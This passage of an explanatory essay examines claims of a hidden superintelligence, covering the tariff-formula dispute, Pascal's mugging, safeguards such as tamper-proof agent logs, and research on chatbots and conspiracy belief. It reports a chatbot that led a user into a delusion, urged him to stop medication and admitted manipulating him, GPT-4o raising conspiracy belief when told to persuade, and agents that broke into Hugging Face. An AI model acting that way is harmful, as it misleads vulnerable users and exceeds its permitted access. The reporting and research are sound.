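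Officials also gave conflicting accounts of who wrote the formula. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the White House credited the Council of Economic Advisers, whose chairman said it came from "someone else in the administration". Another adviser named the US Trade Representative, and the treasury secretary denied any involvement. Economists were mocking the formula and markets were falling, so officials had good reason to disown it whoever wrote it, even though their answers look suspicious.

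Press reports pointed to a possible human source for the tariff method from the start. The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump’s whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025) reported that aides had prepared a menu of options and that Trump personally chose the one used. The Post couldn't establish who had proposed it, but noted that it resembled a method the trade adviser Peter Navarro had published during Trump's first term, which ended almost two years before ChatGPT came out. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighed Even Bigger Tariffs in Push by China Hawk Navarro* (2025) then reported that Navarro had urged either a flat 25 per cent tax on imports or a formula based on trade deficits. In a June 2026 book, two New York Times reporters said that Trump had worked out the rates with Navarro. According to Do's summary of their account, *Trump finalized reciprocal tariff rates moments before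 announcement using back-of-envelope math* (2026), Trump also rejected the official figures and told an aide to look for better ones on Google.

Navarro is therefore the more likely source. Chatbots learn from human writing, so they would tend to suggest a crude method that people already use. We should expect the resemblance even if no official consulted a chatbot. An aide may still have used one to write up the option.

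The claim still deserved attention in April 2025. Office workers ask chatbots for this kind of help every day, so it was plausible from the start and did not need to meet the stricter conditions. It can also be tested, because it concerns one document, a few dozen people and a few weeks, and chatbot accounts usually keep a history. Investigators could find the earliest draft and look for a matching conversation, or question the staff under oath. Anyone with access to the models of early 2025 could ask them a hundred times for a fair way to set tariffs, without mentioning deficits. If only five answers divided the deficit by imports, a chatbot would be an unlikely source unless somebody had already suggested using deficits.

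Proof that an aide had copied the formula from ChatGPT would embarrass the administration, but it wouldn't be evidence of a hidden superintelligence, because the aide would only have been using a tool.

### Pascal's mugging

Some people accept that a hidden superintelligence is very unlikely but argue that we should act on the possibility anyway because the stakes would be so high. They multiply the probability by the stakes, as we do when deciding whether to insure a house against fire. This method works well when the stakes are ordinary.

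Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, wrote a short dialogue about how it can go wrong. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway. He claims to have magical powers and promises to repay Pascal in extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) of them. The expected gain is

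(10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶) − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal can't fault the mathematics and gives up his wallet.

If Pascal had named a lower probability, the mugger could have raised the offer. Yudkowsky (2007), who first stated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, explains why the mugger can always raise it enough to outweigh the lower probability. In a notation that mathematicians use for huge numbers, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion 3s high. The extra arrow makes the number vastly larger but barely complicates the claim. If we assign probabilities mainly by how simple a claim is, they will shrink far more slowly than the offers grow.

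In the version quoted on LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger uses a hidden-simulator claim to demand five dollars, threatening to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill a vast number of people.

One reply is to put a ceiling on how much any outcome can matter. If nothing could be worth more to Pascal than a million happy days, the mugger's offer is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. But it is hard to say why the next million happy days, or the next million lives, should add no value.

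Ignoring probabilities below some threshold is simpler, but any threshold is arbitrary, and a danger that each of a million people reasonably ignores may still kill one of them. This approach also doesn't cover every version of the hidden-superintelligence hypothesis, since a version with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true would be about as likely as some risks that people buy insurance against.

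The economist Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", which lowers a claim's probability in proportion to the number of people whose fate supposedly depends on you. If a stranger says that your five dollars will decide the fate of a trillion people, you would have to be the one person in a trillion who holds that position. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* records Yudkowsky's objection that this could penalise such a claim even when it is probable enough to take into account. A few people have been able to affect millions. A penalty that good evidence can overcome seems right, and the stranger has offered no good evidence.

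The most useful reply comes from an old objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The objection is that some other god might reward disbelief. Likewise, another stranger might reward people who keep their wallets. Someone who says we should obey a hidden superintelligence because it might punish us has to explain why it wouldn't punish obedience instead. Without independent evidence of its goal, we have no reason to think either punishment more likely, and the enormous stakes on each side cancel out.

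### Whether we would do anything differently

High stakes are a reason to pay attention to a claim only if something we can do would change the outcome. If a superintelligence controls everything and hides perfectly, nothing we do would make a predictable difference, so the probability we give that claim shouldn't change how we act.

A machine that somebody built is a harder case. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hidden machine exists, and that if it does, it will kill all eight billion of us. That is 800,000 expected deaths. A programme of inspections with a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping it would save 800 lives on average, which is worth a good deal of money. This figure is too high, because the 1 in 10,000 chance includes machines that are harmless or even helpful, but it would still be large, at 40 lives, if only one hidden machine in twenty were dangerous.

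The argument from stakes can support some actions. Inspecting data centres, keeping agents' logs where the agents can't alter them, and letting outsiders examine unreleased models would all help against a hidden superintelligence. These measures would also help against agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, which is reason enough to pay for them. The possibility of a hidden superintelligence slightly strengthens the case for these measures but adds no new ones.

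Actions that make sense only if the claim is true are much harder to defend. Someone who quits a job to resist the hidden mind gives it up for nothing in the 9,999 cases out of 10,000 where there is nothing to resist. Someone who sets fire to a data centre is certain to do harm, may kill a night guard, and would probably not stop a program that had copies elsewhere. Anyone considering drastic action has reason to ask first whether a smaller step, such as reporting a strange log to a security team, would do more good.

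### Lucky runs and people who gain

Most people underestimate how orderly chance can look. Suppose a share price is equally likely to rise or fall each day. Over 200 trading days, the chance of at least one run of six or more days in the same direction is about 97 per cent. Someone who notices such a run may feel that something is pushing the price, but they would find a similar run in the chart of almost any other share.

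Asking who benefits from an event is a good way to find suspects, but it doesn't prove that any of them caused it. Every large event benefits somebody, and people on opposite sides of a dispute can use the same reasoning. In The Skeptic, Dow recounts that Trump called efforts to restrict AI and data centres a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China, and offered no evidence of a plot. Believers in a hidden AI say that building data centres benefits the AI, so if benefit were proof, there would be a plot behind both the construction and the efforts to restrict it.

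In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) examines a similar accusation, that AI companies warn about the dangers of AI to promote their products or to get rid of smaller competitors. He answers that some of the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. More than half of the 1,580 researchers in one survey, most of them academics, saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. This is strong evidence that the leaders didn't invent the warnings for profit, though a company might still word them now with its competitors partly in mind.

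Alexander's question about timing applies to other claims too. If a person or organisation behaved the same way before they stood to gain, the gain is probably not the reason. A hidden AI can't have caused a county's enthusiasm for large construction projects if the county was just as enthusiastic in 1995.

According to Dow, suspicion becomes conspiracy belief when a secret plot is the only explanation a person will accept. Someone who suspects that an AI company played down a security incident can name the company, a motive and records that a court could demand, and can still believe that the company mostly wants to sell software. Someone who thinks every delay, firing and product launch serves one hidden purpose has stopped comparing explanations. Mocking them both is a mistake, because the first may be right and the second may take the mockery as confirmation.

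### Chatbots that agree with the user

People can now ask a chatbot about a hidden mind and treat its answers as support for their belief. In 2025 the New York Times described a Manhattan accountant who had asked ChatGPT about the idea that we live in a simulation. Over about a week, the chatbot told him that he was one of a few souls placed in a false world to wake it from within, and encouraged him to stop taking his medication and see less of other people. When he accused it of lying, it agreed and said it had been manipulating him. He had taken the first story as evidence of a hidden reality, and he took the confession as evidence too. But a chatbot that tends to go along with its user would have produced both, so neither was evidence about the world.

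One such case can't show how common the problem is, but experiments give a better idea of how strongly a chatbot can change people's beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and instructed chatbots to argue for or against it. With an ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory, and fell by about 13 when it argued against. One participant went from 49 to 99 per cent confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Participants rated the chatbot that misled them as more informative and collaborative than the one that corrected them.

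The chatbots were following instructions to persuade, so these results don't measure how often one would mislead a user unprompted. They show that feeling persuaded by a chatbot is poor evidence that its claims are true. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank to about 5 points. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought average belief below its starting level, and the participant who had reached 99 per cent ended at 10 per cent.

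Someone who has come to believe in a hidden mind through long conversations with a chatbot should not ask that chatbot whether the belief is true. It is better to start a new conversation without the earlier history, ask for the strongest case against the claim, and check its facts elsewhere. If the person has stopped sleeping, stopped taking medication or begun to avoid friends, a doctor or a relative can help more than further argument about the evidence.

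### Talking people out of it

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,190 people who already believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to answer that evidence in a three-round conversation that took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked with it about a neutral topic instead.

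In the first of two studies, belief fell by 21 per cent in the treatment group and 1 per cent in the control group. After treatment, 27 per cent of treated participants were below the midpoint of the scale. The effect had not faded two months later. It was smaller among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world, but it was still present.

Dow explains conspiracy beliefs partly by psychological needs to make sense of uncertainty, to feel secure and in control, and to belong. AI bears on all three, since even its builders disagree about what it will do next. Such needs may well draw people to a theory, but they don't seem to fully explain belief, because eight minutes of counterevidence made believers less certain, though most still believed afterwards. It seems that many had never heard a good answer to the evidence that convinced them.

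A claim about a hidden superintelligence will often concern events so recent that few facts are available to answer it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports on similar conversations held within days of the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points more than in a control group, roughly half the earlier effect. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, so in that study the chatbot relied less on facts and more on asking questions and urging patience. A list of the known facts worked less well than a conversation. Evidence that the benefit carried over to later events was mixed.

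A believer in a hidden AI has a special reason to distrust a chatbot that denies it, and the 2024 conversations did work less well on people who distrusted AI. But Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations still reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a human. The conversations seem to work by giving a specific answer to the evidence the person finds convincing, which a patient friend who has looked up the figures can also do.
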